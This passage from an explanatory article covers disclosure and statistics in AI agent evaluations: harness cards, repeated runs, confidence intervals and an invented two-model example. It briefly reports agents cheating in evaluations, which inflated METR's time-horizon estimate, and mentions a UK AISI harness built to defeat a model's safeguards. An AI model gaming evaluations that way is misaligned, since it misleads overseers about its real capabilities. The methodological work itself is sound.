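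OpenAI has an interest in some of this advice. It asks outside testers to run its models in Codex at least once, which makes sense because customers use Codex. But it also suggests Codex as a shared harness for comparing coding agents, and its models may have an advantage in that harness. In ShellBench, all three OpenAI models scored higher in Codex than in Claude Code.

A report should state the budget next to the score, because a larger budget might raise the score. When UK AISI raised the budget in its simulated cyberattacks from 10 million to 100 million tokens, performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the highest budget. OpenAI recommends calling such a result a lower bound and, where repeated attempts are possible, reporting the expected cost per success. An agent that succeeds in 5% of runs at $10 per run costs about $200 per success, which an attacker might be willing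 to pay despite the low success rate.

The machine an agent runs on can also affect results. Microsoft's *The hidden variables in your agent eval* (2026) describes a test of whether agents prefer Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, when the prompt names no provider. The agent chose Azure, but its user name, "azureuser", appeared in every file path, so the testers couldn't tell whether it preferred Azure or was influenced by the name. In another test with four models, several chose Microsoft's .NET software on Windows and Python or Node.js on Linux for the same task. Microsoft doesn't say how often it repeated each prompt, so some of these switches could be run-to-run variance. Still, using a neutral folder name and noting the operating system takes almost no effort.

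### The Harness Card

Zhang and colleagues, who argue that harnesses often matter more than models, propose that every benchmark submission include a *Harness Card*, a form with seven layers that each cover one part of the harness. The table shows the main details each layer requires and Zhang and colleagues' sample entries for the full harness in their experiment.

| Layer | Required details include | Sample entry |
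|---|---|---|
| Execution | Where the agent runs, access to files and the network, limits on steps and time | SWE-bench's standard containers, 50 steps, 120 seconds per step |
| Tool | List of tools, format of descriptions and errors, which errors lead to a retry | Tools relevant to the task, short descriptions, structured errors |
| Context | Size limit, how the harness shortens or searches earlier text, lasting memory | 32,000 tokens, summaries of old steps, a keyword search that retrieves five of them |
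| Scheduling | Stopping rule, retries, delegation to other agents, return to earlier states | Three attempts with growing pauses, return to any of the last three saved states |
| Observability | What the harness logs, and whether others can examine failures afterwards | Full logs, ten saved states |
| Verification | How the harness reads and checks the model's output | Self-checks, validation of all output, detection of anomalies |
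| Governance | Permissions, side effects, handling of secrets, human approval | Mostly a list of permitted actions |

This card differs from one for the minimal harness in at least three layers, which is a good reason not to credit the higher scores to any one of them.

The sample also shows how easy it is to leave gaps. Zhang and colleagues require testers to list the tools and state whether the agent has network access, but the sample and their longer specification of the same harness omit both details. Network access matters on SWE-bench because the tasks come from public software projects, so an agent with internet access might look up the published fix.

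The card covers only the harness, with no field for the model's version, its reasoning effort, the number of runs or how each run ended. Zhang and colleagues describe the models separately, but mostly state that they used the official APIs with default settings, an output limit of 4,096 tokens and a timeout of 180 seconds. Defaults can change, so someone who repeats the experiment later may test a different configuration without knowing it.

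### Guidance from researchers and governments

Bjarnason and colleagues at KTH recommend that testers run each task several times, use a power calculation to choose the number of runs, and report pass@k and pass^k alongside the average. They also complain that too few papers state how many runs are behind a score. Their advice addresses chance variation but not disclosure of the harness, so it works best combined with a Harness Card.

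NIST's draft guidance, AI 800-2, covers both language models and agents. It advises evaluators to consider publishing results for each task as well as totals, and to qualify their claims. It describes releasing transcripts as an emerging practice. The draft treats the number of runs per task mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty, and Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) criticises this. The Princeton researchers, who used five runs per task in their own work, want repeated runs to be a fundamental requirement and want evaluators to report the variance within each task. Requiring repeated runs is right for measuring consistency, but extra tasks are often a better use of money for estimating average performance.

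The AAIMES Network, also known as NAAIMES, is an international group of official evaluators that includes the UK and the US. Its best-practice document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), excludes tests of agents and refusals from its scope but notes that many of its practices also apply to agents. For harnesses, an especially useful practice is to record each change made to the setup between runs, the reason for it and its effect on the results. Without this record, a tester could try ten sets of instructions and publish only the best result, and readers would not know about the other nine.

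A companion post, AAIMES Network's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, recommends confidence intervals for almost all evaluations. In its example, a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, with a 95% interval from 74% to 89%. If another model gets 87 right, the intervals overlap, and there may be no statistical reason to consider it better.

That conclusion is reasonable for 83 and 87, but overlapping intervals are a poor test when both models attempt the same questions. Suppose the second model answers the same 83 questions correctly and ten more. Its interval would run from 86% to 97% and still overlap the first model's. Yet if the models were equally good, all ten disagreements would favour the same model only 0.2% of the time. A report that compares two configurations should therefore include an interval for the difference between their scores.

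A report should also state whether each interval applies only to the tasks tested or also to similar tasks. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* warns that common analyses can mix up different notions of performance and fail to quantify uncertainty accurately.

Released run records let other people find mistakes that the testers missed. Liu found the ungraded airline runs only because the leaderboard had published its files. *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* describes how NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) searches transcripts with AI tools to find runs that cheated. METR's first estimate of GPT-5.4's time horizon fell from about 13 hours to about 6 after human reviewers found that some successes came from cheating.

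### How much published results disclose

Developers publish many of their own test results in model reports, also known as system cards. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro with STREAM, a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risks. The paper covers these three because their documentation was among the most detailed at the time. A standard for these tests does not ensure that developers disclose as much about tests of coding or office work.

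When people repeat a published score, they often leave out details needed to interpret it. Zhang and colleagues collected published examples of harness effects, and one row of their table shows Grok 4 rising from 58.6% in SWE-agent, an academic harness, to between 72% and 75% in a harness labelled only "xAI scaffold". A reader can't tell from this label which tools the harness had or how many runs produced the range. Another row gives 76.4% for a "Fixed model" without the model's name or its score before the harness changed.

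The KTH experiment is a much better example. Bjarnason and colleagues identify one of their models as "Devstral-2-123B-Instruct-2512", which includes its size and version, and state that they used Mistral's own API. They name both harnesses, explain that neither shortens the context, and give the mean, standard deviation, and lowest and highest scores of ten rounds for every setting. Another team could repeat the test and tell whether its result was unusual.

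### A complete report

Suppose a laboratory tests two models, A and B, in two harnesses on 100 data-analysis tasks, with five runs of every task in each configuration. Harness X comes from A's developer, and Harness Y is an independent open-source program. The laboratory announces:

> Model A solves 68% of tasks, ahead of Model B with 57%.

In this invented example, both numbers come from actual runs, but they are misleading. The laboratory picked A's 68% because it was the best of five rounds in Harness X (68%, 61%, 66%, 63% and 62%). B's 57% comes from its first round in the same harness. The announcement omits the other eight rounds in Harness X and all results from Harness Y.

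A full report would begin with the claim, which is how the two models rank in each harness on these tasks. It would then give the conditions:

- Both models ran at medium reasoning effort and default temperature through their developers' own APIs, with filters on and fallback off. The report lists the exact model identifiers.
- The laboratory used Harness X 4.2 and Harness Y 1.9 without changes, in identical Linux containers, with a limit of 100 steps. A Harness Card for each is in the appendix.
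- All 2,000 runs took place from 5 to 9 October 2026 in random order. If a provider had updated something on the third day, the change would have affected both harnesses about equally.
- The laboratory paid for the test itself, and neither developer saw the results before publication.

The main table shows how the 500 runs of each configuration ended.

| Ending | A in X | A in Y | B in X | B in Y |
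|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 320 (64.0%) | 272 (54.4%) | 292 (58.4%) | 297 (59.4%) |
| Wrong result | 118 (23.6%) | 112 (22.4%) | 126 (25.2%) | 121 (24.2%) |
| Model refusal | 15 (3.0%) | 16 (3.2%) | 42 (8.4%) | 40 (8.0%) |
| Provider block | 10 (2.0%) | 46 (9.2%) | 4 (0.8%) | 5 (1.0%) |
| Partial refusal | 5 (1.0%) | 4 (0.8%) | 9 (1.8%) | 8 (1.6%) |
| Harness or infrastructure error | 7 (1.4%) | 20 (4.0%) | 8 (1.6%) | 9 (1.8%) |
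| Budget exhausted | 22 (4.4%) | 27 (5.4%) | 17 (3.4%) | 18 (3.6%) |
| Never graded | 3 (0.6%) | 3 (0.6%) | 2 (0.4%) | 2 (0.4%) |
| *Tasks solved in all five runs* | *39 of 100* | *29 of 100* | *33 of 100* | *34 of 100* |

A leads in Harness X and B leads in Harness Y. The next table gives 95% intervals in percentage points. They were calculated by assuming that differences between tasks and differences between runs contribute equally to the variance of a single run's result, and that success probabilities in any two configurations have a correlation of 0.8 across tasks. A real report would estimate the variance contributions and the correlation from the data.

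| Comparison | Difference | Interval for these 100 tasks | Interval for similar tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A minus B in Harness X | +5.6 | +1.3 to +9.9 | −0.5 to +11.7 |
| A minus B in Harness Y | −5.0 | −9.3 to −0.7 | −11.1 to +1.1 |
| Interaction | 10.6 | 4.5 to 16.7 | 2.0 to 19.2 |

The laboratory can use these results to check each sentence it might want to publish.

| Sentence | Do the data support it? |
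|---|---|
| "On these tasks, A succeeded more often than B in Harness X, and B succeeded more often than A in Harness Y." | Yes. Both intervals for these tasks exclude zero. |
| "A is the better model." | No. The order reverses, and the averages over both harnesses are 59.2% and 58.9%. |
| "A will beat B in Harness X on similar tasks." | No. The interval for similar tasks includes zero. |
| "The choice of harness affects the two models differently on tasks like these." | Yes. The interval for the interaction excludes zero even for similar tasks. |
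| "A refuses more often in Harness Y." | No. A itself refused 15 runs in X and 16 in Y. Its provider's filter blocked 36 more runs. |
| "In Harness X, B itself refuses these tasks more often than A." | Yes. Even if A would have refused all ten blocked runs, its total would be 25, compared with 42 for B. |
| "In Harness Y, B itself refuses these tasks more often than A." | No. The filter stopped 46 of A's runs, and A might have refused some or all of them. |
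| "A can solve at most 64% of these tasks." | No. The laboratory tried only two harnesses, and 22 runs in Harness X ran out of budget. |

The endings also help to explain the reversal. If the laboratory leaves out provider blocks and errors, A succeeds in 66.3% of the remaining runs in Harness X and 62.7% in Harness Y, compared with 59.8% and 61.1% for B. A then leads in both harnesses, though its lead in Y is too small to support a firm conclusion. Customers experience the blocks and errors, so B's lead in Harness Y when all runs are counted is real for them, but it is weak evidence that B is better at the tasks.

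The omitted runs might have been unusually hard, so the laboratory should check them task by task. In its records, all 46 blocks in Harness Y occurred on ten tasks, and the filter blocked every run on nine of them. On the same ten tasks, A succeeded in 31 of 50 runs in Harness X and 2 of 50 in Harness Y. These tasks account for 29 of the 48 successes that A lost by moving to Y. The filter probably reacts to something that Harness Y includes in its requests, and the developers of Y could look for it in the logs.

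Zhang and colleagues would also report how large the interaction is compared with the noise:

η²ₚ = SS_interaction / (SS_interaction + SS_error)

SS_interaction is the sum of squares due to the interaction, and SS_error is the sum due to differences between repeats. Based on the scores of whole rounds, the value here would be about 0.42. With 500 tasks and the same interaction, it would rise to about 0.79, because averaging over more tasks reduces noise. Zhang and colleagues warn that the measure tends to be too high in small tests and doesn't show whether the ranking reverses. The interaction of 10.6 points, reported with its interval, is easier to understand and to compare between tests.

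### The cost of repeated runs

Running every model in several harnesses takes more work than running each model once, but most of the details in a full report take almost no extra work because the testers already have them. They know which harness they used, and their software can usually count how many runs ended in each way.

For some tasks, repeated runs also cost less than one might expect. Zhang and colleagues spent $215.79 on the 1,800 final runs of their coding experiment, or about 12 cents per run. At that rate, the invented test would cost about $240. Other tests cost far more. ARC Prize paid more than $17,000 to test GPT-6 Astra in one configuration.

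The smallest design that Zhang and colleagues consider valid tests two models in each of two harnesses and keeps the tasks, environment, grading, API settings and stopping rules the same. They don't specify how many times to repeat each task. A reasonable minimum is running 50 tasks twice in each of the four configurations, which makes 400 runs and would cost about $48 at the same price.

A test this small can only detect large effects. With the variances assumed above, it has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 14 points between two configurations on the same tasks, or an interaction of about 19 points. It would almost certainly have detected the 80-point drop in GPT-5.2's refusal rate in DrugAgent, but it could easily have missed the 12-point interaction between Astra and Fable on ShellBench. If the test finds no difference, the report should state how large a difference it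 could have missed.

Testers who can't afford both repeated runs and a second harness should keep the repeated runs and limit their claim to the harness they used.

### Secret parts of commercial harnesses

A Harness Card doesn't require source code. A company that wants to keep its harness's instructions and code private can still disclose that its product summarises old steps and retries failed calls three times. Outside testers, who often can't see the instructions or code, can state the product's version and their own settings and add whatever the logs show. They can write "not disclosed" in the remaining fields, so that readers know which explanations for a score nobody could check.

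Some details should stay private for safety. A harness like the one UK AISI built to defeat GPT-5.5's safeguards would help attackers if its code were public. The AAIMES Network recommends different levels of detail for the public, for trusted bodies such as governments, and for the developer, who needs the full findings to fix the problem. The public version can still include a general description of the method, the budget and the results. The network also advises keeping some test tasks private so that developers can't train on them. This limits which run records testers can release, but they can still publish the outcome of every run, identifying each task by number.

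Disclosure alone doesn't stop a company from trying several harnesses and publishing only the results from the one that favours its model. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this problem but don't solve it. Such selection would be harder to hide if the company chose its harnesses before the test and listed every one it tried.

### Harnesses that change before the report appears

Commercial harnesses change so often that a report may describe an old version by the time it is published. Microsoft points out that coding agents and their extensions update themselves, and that an update can change the hidden instructions without notice. Such an update alone might shift a score within days.

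A report should record versions and dates. Microsoft recommends including an "environment manifest" with every result, listing the operating system and the versions of the model, harness and tools. If a later test gives a different score, testers can start by comparing the manifests. Microsoft also argues that updates to the product don't create a gap between the test and reality, because they affect testers and users equally. That is true on the day of the test, but a customer who reads the report three months later may have a different product.

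Testers can turn off automatic updates during a test and, if the old version is still available, run both versions on the same tasks afterwards. Similarly, when METR moved its time-horizon tests to new software and expanded its tasks, it announced the change and retested models under the new conditions so that readers would not mistake a change in the test for progress. Repeating everything after each update would be too expensive, but even a small set of tasks can reveal a large change. With 20 tasks and five runs of each before and after an update, a tester has an 80% chance of detecting a change of about 14 points on those tasks.
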